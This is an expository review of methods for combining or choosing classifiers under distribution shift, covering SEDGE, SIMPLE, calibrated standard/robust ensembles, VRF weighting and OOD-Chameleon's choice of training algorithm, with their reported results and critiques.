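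Li and colleagues tested a random ensemble, which averages the outputs of models drawn at random for each image. It scored 44.5% with the smaller pool and 46.0% with the larger, far below the best single model. But the pool includes AlexNet and two SqueezeNets, which are small, old networks, and a random draw often includes some of them. Beating this ensemble shows that leaving out poor models helps, but a fixed list of good models would also leave them out.

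How much SEDGE gains from matching models to images is unknown, because Li and colleagues' main comparisons do not include a control that uses the same weights for every image. This control would learn one weight per model, use the same pool, adapters and training domains as SEDGE, and keep the same number of models. The difference in accuracy between the two would be the value of adapting to each image. If fixed weights scored 73.5% with the larger pool, only 0.6 points of SEDGE's 2.6-point lead would come from the matching.

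The closest thing to evidence for matching is a ranking of the models by their total weight at each TerraIncognita location. A CLIP model came first at two locations and MAE-ViT-Huge at the other two. The smaller CLIP model ranked between third and sixth at three locations but 13th of 17 at the fourth, where it performs poorly. Unlike many selectors for numerical optimisers, SEDGE evidently does not just learn to favour one model everywhere.

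However, each of the four rankings comes from a separate network, trained on the three locations where it wasn't tested. The rankings may differ because of the training data, even if each network gives much the same weights to every image. The CLIP models also received large weights at some locations without improving SEDGE's average accuracy on TerraIncognita, which stayed at 56.8%.

One could test whether the matching helps by shuffling the image embeddings among the test images, so that each image gets the weights meant for another. Shuffling within one domain leaves the overall use of each model unchanged and needs no new training. If accuracy hardly fell, the matching would be adding little. Vermetten and colleagues did something similar for optimisers when they trained a selector on shuffled labels.

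### SIMPLE and a pool of 283 models

Li, Ren and colleagues (2023), most of whom had also worked on SEDGE, developed the idea further in *SIMPLE*. SIMPLE keeps the label adapter and a matching network that picks several models for each image and combines their outputs. The team compared 283 pretrained models and found that none was best on all unseen domains.

*SIMPLE* also gives a theoretical argument, which its project page calls "no free lunch". A model's error on a new distribution depends on how well the model fits that distribution, and any fixed model does well on some distributions and badly on others. For example, a new source might produce only images that a classifier gets right, or only images that it gets wrong. This is a good reason not to rely on a single model. But like the no-free-lunch theorems, the argument also applies to selectors, so it does not show that the matching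 network can identify the right models for a new domain.

According to the paper's abstract, SIMPLE improved on the best earlier results by 3.9% on average and by up to 12.2% on one dataset, and enlarging the pool added a further 6.1%. *Rethinking Multi-domain Generalization with A General Learning Objective* (2024) lists the averages as 72.0% with the smaller pool and 78.1% with the 283 models. Enlarging the pool helped most on DomainNet, where accuracy rose from 49.2% to 61.9%, and least on TerraIncognita, where it rose from 57.6% to 59.0%. The project page recommends large pools and, above all, diverse ones. A larger and more diverse pool could also help a combination with fixed weights, but neither the abstract nor the project page compares SIMPLE with such a combination.

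A single strong model can do as well as a pool of many frozen ones. *Rethinking Multi-domain Generalization with A General Learning Objective* reports beating the 283-model version by 0.1 points with a method that uses one pretrained model and fine-tuning. HyperAI's leaderboard *domain generalization on terraincognita* lists several fine-tuned models above SIMPLE's 59.0%, with the best at 64.3%. One of them, at 61.9%, starts from a CLIP model of the same design as one in SEDGE's larger pool. These methods differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of weighting.

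SIMPLE was still competitive in 2025. *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2025) ranks SIMPLE's 78.1% second among the methods it groups with one common CLIP design. Other researchers have moved the selection inside a single network. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) trains a network with several specialised parts, called experts, and reports 90.9% on PACS, against 87.3% for an earlier design of this type. Because the experts learn together, this result is weak evidence about choosing among models that are already trained.

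### Fixed weights against weights that vary with the input

Some recent work learns a single weight for each model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) trains a strong model on labels from several weaker ones. The weaker models vary much more in quality on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, so the method starts with equal weights and learns during training which models to weight more heavily. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) points out that fixed weights tuned to one distribution may work poorly on another, and proposes a way of setting them that held up better as the proportions of the classes changed.

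Zhou and Lin (2026), in *When Does Dynamic Ensembling Pay Off?*, made the comparison that is missing for SEDGE, but with models that predict numbers from tabular data. They trained five different models on an old source and froze them. They then used labelled examples from the new source to fit the best fixed weights and six alternatives, five of which vary the weights with the input. The final round used four new datasets with three runs each, giving 72 comparisons. The alternative had a higher error than the fixed weights in 40 of them, and 30 times the error in one.

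Zhou and Lin keep the fixed weights unless an alternative clearly beats them on 92 further labelled examples. Under this rule, 10 of the 12 runs in the final round kept the fixed weights. The other two switched to weights that vary with the input, which reduced the error by 11% and 16%. Of 36 earlier runs under the same rule, 11 had used weights that vary with the input.

They also damaged the models' predictions artificially and found that varying the weights helped only if different models stayed accurate for different kinds of input. If the same model stayed accurate everywhere, or all of them suffered equally, the gain was practically zero. Making the models more diverse in general helped fixed weights more than input-dependent ones, which narrowed the possible advantage of adapting to the input. This is a reason to doubt that SIMPLE's gains from a diverse pool are evidence of good matching.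 On the real datasets, how much the models disagreed also didn't predict whether varying the weights would help.

A small trial on labelled examples was a much better guide. Zhou and Lin divided the inputs into eight groups, fitted separate weights for each, and used cross-validation to check whether these beat a single set of weights. Across 12 shifts, the estimated gain had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the actual gain on new test data. The correlation was 0.83 when four more shifts were included.

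The gain from varying the weights depends heavily on labelled examples. In the artificial experiments, it was close to zero with 64 labels, modest with 128 and substantial with 256. DomainBed allows no labels from the left-out domain, so SEDGE and SIMPLE have to learn their weights entirely on the old domains. In one example from Zhou and Lin, on a dataset of Californian house prices, each model was weighted by its estimated reliability for the input, using estimates learned from the old source. The error was about 50% higher than with equal weights.

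## Combining a standard and a robust classifier by their confidence

A system with only two classifiers, one better on familiar inputs and the other on unfamiliar ones, may not need to learn any weights. It can use the classifiers' confidences to decide which one to rely on for each input. A classifier's confidence is the highest probability it gives to any class.

The pair usually consists of a standard model, trained only for accuracy on the available data, and a robust model, designed not to rely on cues that may not hold elsewhere. The robust model is often more accurate on data from other sources but less accurate on familiar data. The user doesn't know which kind an input is, and sorting inputs by familiarity can lose more accuracy by mistaking familiar inputs for unfamiliar ones than it gains.

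Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, proposed ID-calibrated ensembles, where "ID" stands for in-distribution. The method has three steps:

1. Run both models on labelled familiar examples kept out of training.
2. Calibrate each model by temperature scaling, which divides its raw class scores by a number *T* before turning them into probabilities. Choose *T* so that the model's average confidence on these examples equals its accuracy.
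3. For a new input, run both models, average their calibrated probabilities with equal weights, and predict the class with the highest average.

A higher *T* lowers a model's confidence but never changes its own predicted class. None of the steps uses data from the new source.

### How the more confident model decides

As an invented example, suppose the classes are "cat" and "dog". For a sketch of a dog, the standard model gives "dog" a probability of 0.25 and the robust model gives it 0.80. The average is 0.525, so the ensemble predicts "dog", as the robust model does.

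If the standard model, which needs *T* = 2, had not been calibrated, its probabilities for the sketch would be 0.90 for "cat" and 0.10 for "dog". The average for "dog" would drop to 0.45, and the ensemble would be wrong only because the standard model's raw confidence is too high.

With two classes, the average always follows the more confident model. If one model gives the first class a probability *p* above one half, and the other gives the second class a probability *q* above one half, the average for the first class is

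(*p* + 1 − *q*) / 2

which exceeds one half exactly when *p* is greater than *q*. The ensemble is then a selector whose only features are the two confidences, although it has to run both models to obtain them. With more classes, the average can also favour a class that neither model ranked first.

### Results on eleven natural shifts

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on eleven shifts they class as natural. In some, the new images came from other places. For example, models trained on satellite data from other continents were tested on data from Africa. Other shifts changed the style of the images or the subcategories, for instance from black bears and sloth bears to brown bears and polar bears. The robust models came from several earlier methods. For some, the developers had trained only the last layer of a pretrained network. For ImageNet, the robust model was CLIP without fine-tuning.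 The table gives average accuracies.

| Model | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3% | 74.5% |

The ensemble matched or beat the better of its two models on ten of the eleven shifted datasets and on eight of the nine familiar ones. There are fewer familiar datasets because three of the shifts start from ImageNet. The ensemble also helped when the robust model was less accurate on the shifted data. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test images for ImageNet, the standard model scored 71.5% and the robust model 61.9%, so a rule that used the robust model for everything new would have scored almost ten points lower than the standard model.

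DomainNet and CelebA don't have this tradeoff. On both, the robust model was also four to five points better on familiar data, so a user would have chosen it anyway.

Part of the gain comes from averaging two models. On six datasets, Kumar and colleagues also calibrated and averaged two robust models. This pair scored 76.2% on shifted data, against 76.5% for a pair of one standard and one robust model. The difference was larger on familiar data, where the two robust models scored 89.7% and the mixed pair 91.8%. Two robust models could therefore do about as well on shifted data, and the mixed pair is useful mainly because it doesn't sacrifice accuracy on familiar data.

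The strongest earlier method for avoiding the tradeoff was self-training, in which a model labels a large amount of unlabelled data and a new model learns from those labels. Kumar and colleagues compared the two methods on all three datasets from the study that introduced this version of self-training.

| Dataset | Self-training, familiar | Ensemble, familiar | Self-training, shifted | Ensemble, shifted |
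|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropland | 95.3% | 95.6% | 90.6% | 91.3% |
| Landcover | 77.0% | 77.2% | 61.0% | 60.8% |
| CelebA | 93.1% | 94.5% | 78.7% | 77.6% |

They describe the ensemble as matching or outperforming self-training. On shifted data, it did better on one dataset and worse on two, by margins within the reported uncertainty, so "matching" is the safer description. The ensemble needs no unlabelled data, but it runs two models and so takes twice as much computation as the single model that self-training produces. The comparison left out a stronger version of self-training that also uses unlabelled data from the new source.

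### What calibration adds

Kumar and colleagues measured the effect of calibration by averaging the same models without it. Across 14 datasets (the eleven natural shifts and three artificial ones), accuracy on shifted data fell from 74.7% to 73.1%, below the robust model's 74.6%. On familiar data it fell from 90.0% to 89.4%.

On DomainNet, calibration raised accuracy on shifted data from 78.7% to 86.1%, but on six other natural shifts it added only 0.1 to 1.3 points. Calibration helps most when one model is much more overconfident than the other.

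A more obvious use of the familiar examples is to choose the weights for the two models that give the highest accuracy on those examples. This did about as well on familiar data but reached only 72.1% on shifted data. On ImageNet-R, which contains art and other renditions of ImageNet's objects, an uncalibrated average scored 77.5% with equal weights and 64.0% with tuned weights. Tuning favours the fine-tuned model because it is better on ImageNet itself, but that model is much worse than the other on renditions. Selectors for numerical optimisers failed similarly when they learned to favour the best optimiser in their training collection.

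### Two conditions for the ensemble to work

Kumar and colleagues explain the results with a simplified model. They assume that, for inputs of a given class, the two models' outputs are independent of each other. This could hold if the standard model relied only on the background and the robust model only on the object. If the classes are also equally common and both models are calibrated, Bayes' rule gives

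P(class | both outputs) ∝ P(class | standard output) × P(class | robust output)

On familiar data, multiplying the two models' probabilities then gives the lowest error of any way of combining their outputs. The practical method averages the probabilities instead, which Kumar and colleagues found slightly more reliable on shifted data. With two classes, both rules predict the same class.

The first condition is calibration, which the user can check on familiar data. The second concerns what happens to the standard model's cues on the new source. Kumar and colleagues distinguish three cases:

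- The cues are missing. A standard model that recognises sloth bears by their shaggy manes finds no manes on polar bears. In the simplified model, it then gives every class the same probability, so the robust model decides.
- The cues are weaker. Both models become overconfident by the same factor, which doesn't affect which class has the highest product. Multiplying is still the best way to combine them.
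- The cues reverse, so that they point to the wrong class. The ensemble's accuracy then lies between those of the two models.

These results also require each class to be as common in the new source as in the old one. Independence is a strong assumption too, since two networks trained on similar data often make the same mistakes.

### When a background cue reverses

Waterbirds, an artificial dataset, is an example of the third case. In its training images, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. The shifted test data uses the opposite combinations.

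In another example with invented probabilities, the image shows a waterbird standing on land. The standard model relies on the background and gives "landbird" a probability of 0.95. The robust model relies on the bird's shape and gives "waterbird" 0.85. The average for "waterbird" is 0.45, so the ensemble wrongly predicts "landbird".

The error doesn't come from poor calibration on familiar data. If both models are calibrated there and their outputs are independent given the class, the odds of "waterbird" for an image with these outputs are

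(0.05 / 0.95) × (0.85 / 0.15) ≈ 0.30

or a probability of about 23%. Following the standard model is therefore correct for 77% of such images from the familiar source. If the background's meaning reverses completely, the first fraction turns upside down, the odds rise to about 108, and "waterbird" is 99% likely. The same two outputs now call for the opposite answer. As in the two-worlds argument, familiar data cannot show which source an image comes from.

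Kumar and colleagues tested three datasets with reversed cues. Besides Waterbirds, they used MNLI, where words such as "never" stop indicating that two sentences contradict each other, and CivilComments, where mentions of a Christian identity stop indicating that a comment is harmless. For these datasets, they measured accuracy on shifted data as accuracy on the group of examples where the model does worst. The standard models averaged 61% and the robust models 83%. The overall averages imply about 75% for the ensemble, roughly eight points below the robust models. On the natural shifts, the ensemble was 2.2 points more accurate than the robust models.

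The models' confidence gave little indication of the standard model's lower accuracy. On the shifted CivilComments data, both models had an average confidence of about 80%, but the standard model was right on 57% of examples and the robust model on 84%.

### Does calibration survive a shift?

One objection is that models calibrated on familiar data may not stay calibrated on unfamiliar data. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested this by distorting CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images in 16 ways, such as blur, at five strengths each. They measured the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If a model is 90% confident on a group and right on 70% of it, the gap is 20 points.

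On distorted CIFAR-10 images, temperature scaling cut the median error from 12.7 points to 4.9, but for a quarter of the distortions the error was still 18 points or more. On ImageNet the median fell only from 10.2 points to 7.2, and on a dataset of advertising clicks it rose from 9.7 to 11.3. Averaging ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights did better on both image datasets, with median errors of 3.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on ImageNet.

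Later work has found the same weakness. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) calibrated models for satellite images on clear pictures and tested them under simulated cloud. For one model under fairly heavy cloud, the calibration error was 40.0 points before temperature scaling and 40.3 after it. Changing how a model is trained may work better, but that doesn't help someone who has to combine two finished models. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) uses a training method that needs no data from the new source, and reports an error of 2.4 points on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals.

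Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in their own models. After calibration, the standard models' average error rose from 1.6 points on familiar data to 11.3 on shifted data, and the robust models' rose from 2.3 to 6.8. They argue that the ensemble depends on how the two models' confidences compare, so errors that affect both equally do no harm. For example, a shift that doubles the log-odds of both models makes both more confident but doesn't change which is more confident.

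This answer is only partly satisfactory, because the comparison can also be wrong. On the African satellite data in Landcover, the standard model was more confident on average than the robust model (72% against 66%) but less accurate (56% against 60%). The ensemble still scored 60.8%, slightly more than either. Its accuracy depends on which model is more confident on the inputs where they disagree, and the standard model may have gained its higher average on inputs that both models got right. An experimenter could check this by taking the inputs that only one model gets right and counting how often that model is the more confident one.

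The ensemble's confidence needs separate care if a user wants to abstain on doubtful inputs. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) cites conflicting evidence on whether ensembles are better calibrated than their members, including a theoretical result that calibrated members do not guarantee a calibrated average. For example, if two calibrated and independent models both give "dog" a probability of 80%, the true probability is about 94%, but the average is 80%.

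### Weighting by distance to known failures

Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024), in *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*, used a signal other than confidence to combine CLIP with a version of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet. CLIP without fine-tuning is called a zero-shot model because it classifies an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and needs no labelled examples. Combining the two models by confidence would require care, since *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) describes CLIP as well calibrated before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning can change that.

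Zhu and colleagues' method, VRF, instead looks at where the zero-shot model is known to fail:

1. It collects the training images that the fine-tuned model gets right and the zero-shot model gets wrong, and stores the fine-tuned model's embedding of each.
2. For a new image, it measures the distance *d* from the image's embedding to this set. To limit the effect of mislabelled images, it uses a near neighbour instead of the very nearest.
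3. It averages the two models' probabilities, giving the fine-tuned model the weight 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>(*d* − *a*)/*b*</sup>), where *a* and *b* are constants chosen on familiar data.

With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.6, the fine-tuned model's weight falls from about 0.86 for the closest test images, at a distance of 0.4, to about 0.45 for the furthest, at 1.6. The closest were mostly pictures of particular species, such as newts and butterflies, which the model had learned to tell apart during fine-tuning. The furthest were tattoos, cartoons and sketches.

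The justification assumes that the two models' errors are independent. The average with the least variance then gives the fine-tuned model the weight *E*<sub>zs</sub> / (*E*<sub>zs</sub> + *E*<sub>ft</sub>), where *E*<sub>zs</sub> and *E*<sub>ft</sub> are the expected errors of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models on the image. If the zero-shot model's error is three times the fine-tuned model's, the fine-tuned model gets a weight of 0.75. Zhu and colleagues cannot observe these errors on a new image, so they use distance as a proxy. Distance to the whole training set worked less well, because the zero-shot model already gets 68% of ImageNet right and being close to a training image doesn't show which model is better.

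The table compares ways of using the two models. The last column averages five shifted versions of ImageNet.

| Rule | ImageNet | Shifted versions |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot model only | 68.3% | 58.4% |
| Fine-tuned model only | 81.3% | 53.7% |
| Switch models with a detector of unfamiliar images | 81.1% | 58.4% |
| Average the outputs equally | 82.2% | 60.2% |
| Average the outputs, 30% fine-tuned | 78.6% | 61.8% |
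| VRF | 82.3% | 61.8% |
| Average the parameters, 70% fine-tuned | 82.5% | 60.6% |
| Average the parameters, 60% fine-tuned | 82.4% | 61.9% |

Switching between models did worse than averaging them equally. The third row shows one of the two detectors, out of five, that did best on shifted data. Even a perfect detector, which would send every ImageNet image to the fine-tuned model and every shifted image to the zero-shot model, would score 81.3% and 58.4%, below the equal average in both columns. Each model is right on some images of the kind that suits the other, and switching by familiarity discards those correct predictions. Using VRF's own distance as a hard switch also gave 81.3% and 58.4%, so VRF needs gradual weights as well as an informative distance.

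On shifted data, varying the weights by image scores 1.6 points higher than the equal average, the fixed weighting a user would have chosen from ImageNet accuracy alone. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, the gain over a fixed average chosen this way ranged from 0.9 to 3.1 points across the two sizes of CLIP and the other shifts they tested. VRF doesn't always match the more robust model. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that earlier networks misclassified, it scored 48.4% and the zero-shot model scored 50.1%.

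A more serious challenge comes from averaging the two models' parameters, shown in the last row of the table. This gives a single network that takes half as much computation to run as both models. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) credits this technique with a good balance between familiar and shifted data. With 60% of the weight on the fine-tuned model, the averaged network did slightly better than VRF in both columns, even though it uses the same mix for every image.

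A user who saw only ImageNet results would have chosen 70%, which scored 0.1 points higher on ImageNet but 1.3 points lower on shifted data. VRF is less sensitive to such choices. Its accuracy on shifted data stayed between 61.2% and 62.2% across 18 settings of *a* and *b*. It is therefore easier to set without shifted data than a fixed mixture, but no more accurate than the best one. Zhu and colleagues do not list a calibrated ensemble among their five baselines, so how VRF compares with one is an open question.

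VRF also assumes that the zero-shot model can be trusted on images unlike any known failure, and gives it slightly more than half of the weight on them. This is sensible for cartoons and sketches because CLIP saw many kinds of image in pretraining. But a medical scan, for example, could be far from every recorded failure simply because the training data contained nothing similar, and the zero-shot model might do no better than guessing on it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail if CLIP's pretraining has little to do with the task.

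Better fine-tuning may reduce the need for two models. *StarFT* (2025) fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet with a method meant to keep it from relying on spurious cues, and reports that the resulting single model beats the original CLIP on four other datasets. Better fine-tuning can also be combined with the use of two models. When Zhu and colleagues used FLYP, a more robust fine-tuning method, the fine-tuned model alone scored 60.2% on shifted data, a fixed-weight average of its outputs and the zero-shot model's scored 62.8%, and VRF scored 64.0%.

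## Choosing a training algorithm from a description of the data shift

Selection can also happen before a model is trained, by choosing the training algorithm. Suppose most cats in a set of training photographs are indoors and most dogs are outdoors. Ordinary training may produce a classifier that relies on the background and labels a cat in a garden as a dog. Several training algorithms correct for such imbalances, but none is best on every dataset. *OOD-Chameleon* (Jiang and Teney, 2024) trains a selector to pick one, and a 2025 conference version extends the experiments.

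Here an instance is a whole dataset, and the pool consists of training algorithms. The selector chooses one algorithm before training, and the resulting model handles every later input. This is coarser than choosing a model for each input, but the selector never has to handle an unfamiliar input because it uses only the training data.

### Building datasets with known shifts

Jiang and Teney consider tasks with two classes and an attribute that should not affect the label, such as indoors or outdoors. Together these define four groups. Three numbers describe how unbalanced the training data are:

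- The degree of spurious correlation is the share of images with one of the two pairings of class and attribute, for example indoor cats and outdoor dogs.
- The degree of label shift is the share of images in one class, say cats.
- The degree of covariate shift is the share with one attribute value, say indoors.

A value of 0.5 means balance. With 450 indoor cats, 50 outdoor cats, 150 indoor dogs and 350 outdoor dogs, the degrees are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6. The calculation also works backwards. For *n* images, the number of indoor cats must be

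*n* × (*d*<sub>sc</sub> + *d*<sub>ls</sub> + *d*<sub>cs</sub> − 1) / 2

which gives 1,000 × 0.9 / 2 = 450, and the other three group sizes follow. Some combinations are impossible. If all three degrees were 0.2, the number of indoor cats would be negative.

Jiang and Teney can therefore build a dataset with any feasible combination by drawing the right number of images from each group in a large collection. They mainly used CelebA, which has over 200,000 celebrity photographs, each annotated with 40 attributes. In one task, the model predicts whether a person's mouth is slightly open, and the misleading attribute is lipstick.

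Each test set contains equal numbers from all four groups. The score is the worst-group error, the error rate in the group where the model does worst. It does not depend on how common each group will be later, so the selector needs no information about future inputs except that they will come from the same four groups. The score covers outdoor cats, which may be rare in training, but it does not measure the error on pictures that belong to none of the groups.

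### Five algorithms and a classifier that picks one

The pool has five members:

- Ordinary training minimises the average loss.
- GroupDRO minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest.
- Oversampling repeats examples from small groups.
- Undersampling discards examples from large groups.
- Logit adjustment changes the model's raw class scores to offset the imbalance.

The choice of algorithm depends on the dataset. Undersampling, for example, cuts every group to the size of the smallest. If there are four groups and outdoor cats are the smallest, a dataset of 200 images with two outdoor cats shrinks to eight images, while one of 10,000 images with 100 outdoor cats shrinks to 400. Jiang and Teney found that dataset size and the degree of spurious correlation mattered most for choosing between undersampling and oversampling.

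They trained the selector as follows:

1. They built many datasets with different sizes and shifts.
2. They trained a model with each algorithm on each dataset and recorded its worst-group error.
3. They marked an algorithm as suitable for a dataset if its error was within five points of the lowest.
4. They described each dataset by its three degrees of shift, its size and the availability of the misleading attribute, meaning how easily a model can pick it up. For synthetic data they added the number of input dimensions.
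5. They trained a small neural network to predict from this description which algorithms are suitable.

For a new dataset, the selector picks the algorithm with the highest predicted suitability. Treating close results as equally good keeps the network from learning differences that are mostly noise.

For real images, Jiang and Teney estimate availability from embeddings. They divide the images' average distance from the centre of their class by their average distance from the centre of their attribute value. If all the indoor pictures lie close together, whatever animal they show, the ratio is high.

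The second step takes the most computation. The synthetic experiment used 7,392 training datasets, so it required almost 37,000 trained models. These were linear classifiers, and for most image experiments Jiang and Teney also trained only a linear layer, on the frozen features of a ResNet-18 or CLIP model. The second step is needed only once, because the selector can then be used on any number of new datasets.

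### Results against the oracle and fixed algorithms

The table gives average worst-group errors on datasets that the selector was not trained on. The baseline is Jiang and Teney's "global best", the algorithm that performed best on the training datasets. The selector for every image test was trained on CelebA, so the last six rows test it on a different source of images. The COCO images show cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, and the Colored-MNIST images show handwritten digits whose colour can be misleading.

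| Test datasets | Random choice | Global best | Selector | Oracle | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 24.0% | 22.7% | 19.9% | 19.0% | 0.76 |
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 49.8% | 45.9% | 42.7% | 40.4% | 0.58 |
| CelebA, CLIP | 41.6% | 38.7% | 33.5% | 31.8% | 0.75 |
| COCO, ResNet-18 | 42.0% | 37.3% | 36.4% | 33.2% | 0.22 |
| COCO, CLIP | 28.0% | 26.2% | 23.6% | 20.9% | 0.49 |
| Colored-MNIST, ResNet-18 | 28.1% | 25.1% | 23.5% | 21.1% | 0.40 |
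| Colored-MNIST, CLIP | 19.0% | 16.0% | 15.6% | 13.3% | 0.15 |
| OfficeHome, ResNet-18 | 19.3% | 18.2% | 17.9% | 14.8% | 0.09 |
| OfficeHome, CLIP | 15.1% | 14.4% | 13.5% | 11.4% | 0.30 |

The selector beats the baseline in every row, but it closes much less of the gap on new sources of images. The choice of features matters, since on the synthetic data a selector with generic descriptors, such as the number of examples and classes, had an error of 23.9%, about the same as random choice.

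However, the "global best" baseline was not the best single algorithm on these CelebA datasets. Always undersampling had an error of 43.1% with ResNet-18 and 34.6% with CLIP, several points lower. Perhaps the baseline is the algorithm that was most often suitable, which need not have the lowest average error. The selector closes only 15% of the gap with ResNet-18 and 39% with CLIP when undersampling is the baseline. A user would very likely have chosen undersampling based on the training datasets, since the test datasets are a random fifth of the same collection.

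A version that compares algorithms in pairs and counts votes, as SATzilla does, had lower errors (42.0% and 33.0%), closing 41% and 57% of the gap to undersampling. So selection still helps on CelebA, but only by one or two points. On COCO, undersampling would beat the selector if it beat the "global best" by as much as it did on CelebA.

Jiang and Teney repeated the experiment with text in 2025. They built 720 datasets from CivilComments, with mentions of demographic groups as the misleading attribute, and 180 from MultiNLI (the MNLI data above), with negation. They report that the selector beat every fixed algorithm. In one of the four settings, the best fixed algorithm had an error of 21.6%, the selector 20.7% and the oracle 19.4%, so the selector closed 0.41 of the gap between the best fixed algorithm and the oracle.

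They also report that the selector did significantly better than an equal-weight ensemble of several algorithms' models. Equal weighting is a poor hedge here because some members do badly on the metric being scored. Ordinary training, for instance, had a worst-group error of 58.8% on CelebA with ResNet-18.

### How new the unseen shifts are

In the 2025 version, Jiang and Teney made 720 datasets from CelebA by combining 60 sets of shift degrees with three dataset sizes and four pairs of label and attribute. They randomly assigned a fifth of them to the test set. Each dataset has two others that differ from it only in size, and the chance that at least one of those two is in the training set is about 96%.

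The selector's training data therefore already included nearly every test shift, in a dataset of a different size. The synthetic experiment used the same kind of split. Although every dataset contains a shift between its own training and test data, the datasets themselves are in-distribution for the selector. In slides for their 2025 talk, Jiang and Teney accurately describe the scope as "a certain distribution of distribution shifts".

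They argue that the selector doesn't just memorise examples, because a nearest-neighbour rule did worse than the neural network. On CelebA with ResNet-18, the nearest-neighbour rule had an error of 43.5% and a linear selector 44.8%, both worse than always undersampling. These results support their claim that the network learned how the characteristics interact. But a network can learn that by interpolating between neighbouring points of the grid, so the results aren't evidence that it can extrapolate beyond the grid.

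The tests on other sources are harder because the pictures, labels and attributes are all new. For Colored-MNIST, however, Jiang and Teney created the shifts with the same procedure and dataset sizes as for CelebA. OfficeHome is less controlled, since they picked pairs of objects and pairs of styles at random, such as pens and knives in art and clip art, and kept whatever imbalance the available images had. With ResNet-18, the selector gained only 0.3 points on OfficeHome, the smallest gain in the table.

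Jiang and Teney did test the selector outside its training range on one characteristic, dataset size. They trained it on CelebA datasets of up to 1,000 images and tested it on datasets of 2,000 and 3,000. It chose a suitable algorithm, meaning one within five points of the best, for 79% to 84% of these larger datasets, compared with 75% to 79% at the original sizes. This is encouraging, though larger datasets may also make the choice easier by bringing the algorithms' errors closer together. Training the selector only on datasets without a strong spurious correlation, then testing it only on datasets with one, would test unfamiliar shifts more directly.

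### When nobody has labelled the attribute

The selector requires the attribute value of every training image, because two of the three degrees of shift and the availability depend on it. The user must also know which attribute might mislead the model. These requirements are hard to meet because dangerous attributes are often hidden.

When images have no attribute labels, Jiang and Teney cluster each class's images by their embeddings and treat the clusters as attribute values. The table shows how often the selector's choice was suitable. MetaShift is another collection of images of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors.

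| Test datasets | Known attributes | Inferred attributes |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 75.0% | 73.2% |
| CelebA, CLIP | 78.5% | 72.0% |
| MetaShift, ResNet-18 | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| MetaShift, CLIP | 76.7% | 72.6% |

The losses are modest, and in one case the inferred attributes did better. But these figures cover only the choice of algorithm. Undersampling, for example, also requires a group label for each image, and errors in the clusters could make it discard the wrong images. Clustering may also divide the images by some other difference and miss the attribute that matters.

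A simpler option for a user with attribute labels is to set aside some examples of each group, train all five algorithms on the rest, and keep the model with the lowest worst-group error. For linear classifiers on frozen features, this takes only five short runs. A selector is more useful when training takes a lot of compute, or when the smallest group has too few examples to set any aside.

### What manufactured shifts can teach

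A selector trained only on familiar data can learn which option did best on that data, but has no evidence of how the ranking changes after a shift. Jiang and Teney's selector learns from thousands of cases in which a shift has already happened and the correct answers are known. These cases show which algorithm performs best under each kind of shift, so the two-worlds argument does not prevent the selector from learning within the range they cover. Merging collections of optimisation problems helped selectors for a similar reason, but manufacturing shifts lets an experimenter vary each kind separately and produce rare combinations.

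If future datasets come from the same generator, the guarantees for ordinary selection apply, with each dataset counting as one training instance. About 600 datasets are then a fairly small sample, however many images they contain. Jiang and Teney found that the selector improved as they added datasets. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) studies the related theoretical question of how many domains a learner must observe to do well on unobserved ones.

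Training on manufactured shifts may not help with shifts of another kind. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* trained models to predict an optimiser's performance, adding copies of BBOB functions altered by BBOB's order-preserving transformations to the training data, then tested the models on functions left out of training. *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average, was negative in every condition, with medians from −0.94 to −0.16. The copies affected the size of the errors but never made the predictions useful, because the test functions were not order-preserving transformations of the training functions.

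### Other ways to choose a method

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, proposed choosing the method that did best on the benchmark most similar to the new dataset, because methods rank differently on different benchmarks. Among 22 methods, the best on the image benchmark Waterbirds was the second worst on another, NICO++.

They measure similarity by *K*, which compares an ordinary model with one trained with more weight on examples from small groups. *K* is the logarithm of how many times more probable the second model makes the correct labels in the worst group. It is 2.39 for CelebA, where the misleading attribute is a major problem, and −0.47 for NICO++, where it is not. Computing *K* requires two trained models and labelled examples from the worst group, so the algorithm is chosen later than in OOD-Chameleon.

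Matching on *K* can also miss the best method. Bell and colleagues built Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and both have a *K* of 1.32. Yet LISA did best on Waterbirds, while simple reweighting did best on Citybirds. The loss from choosing the wrong one may be small, but *K* evidently leaves out some of what determines which method does best.

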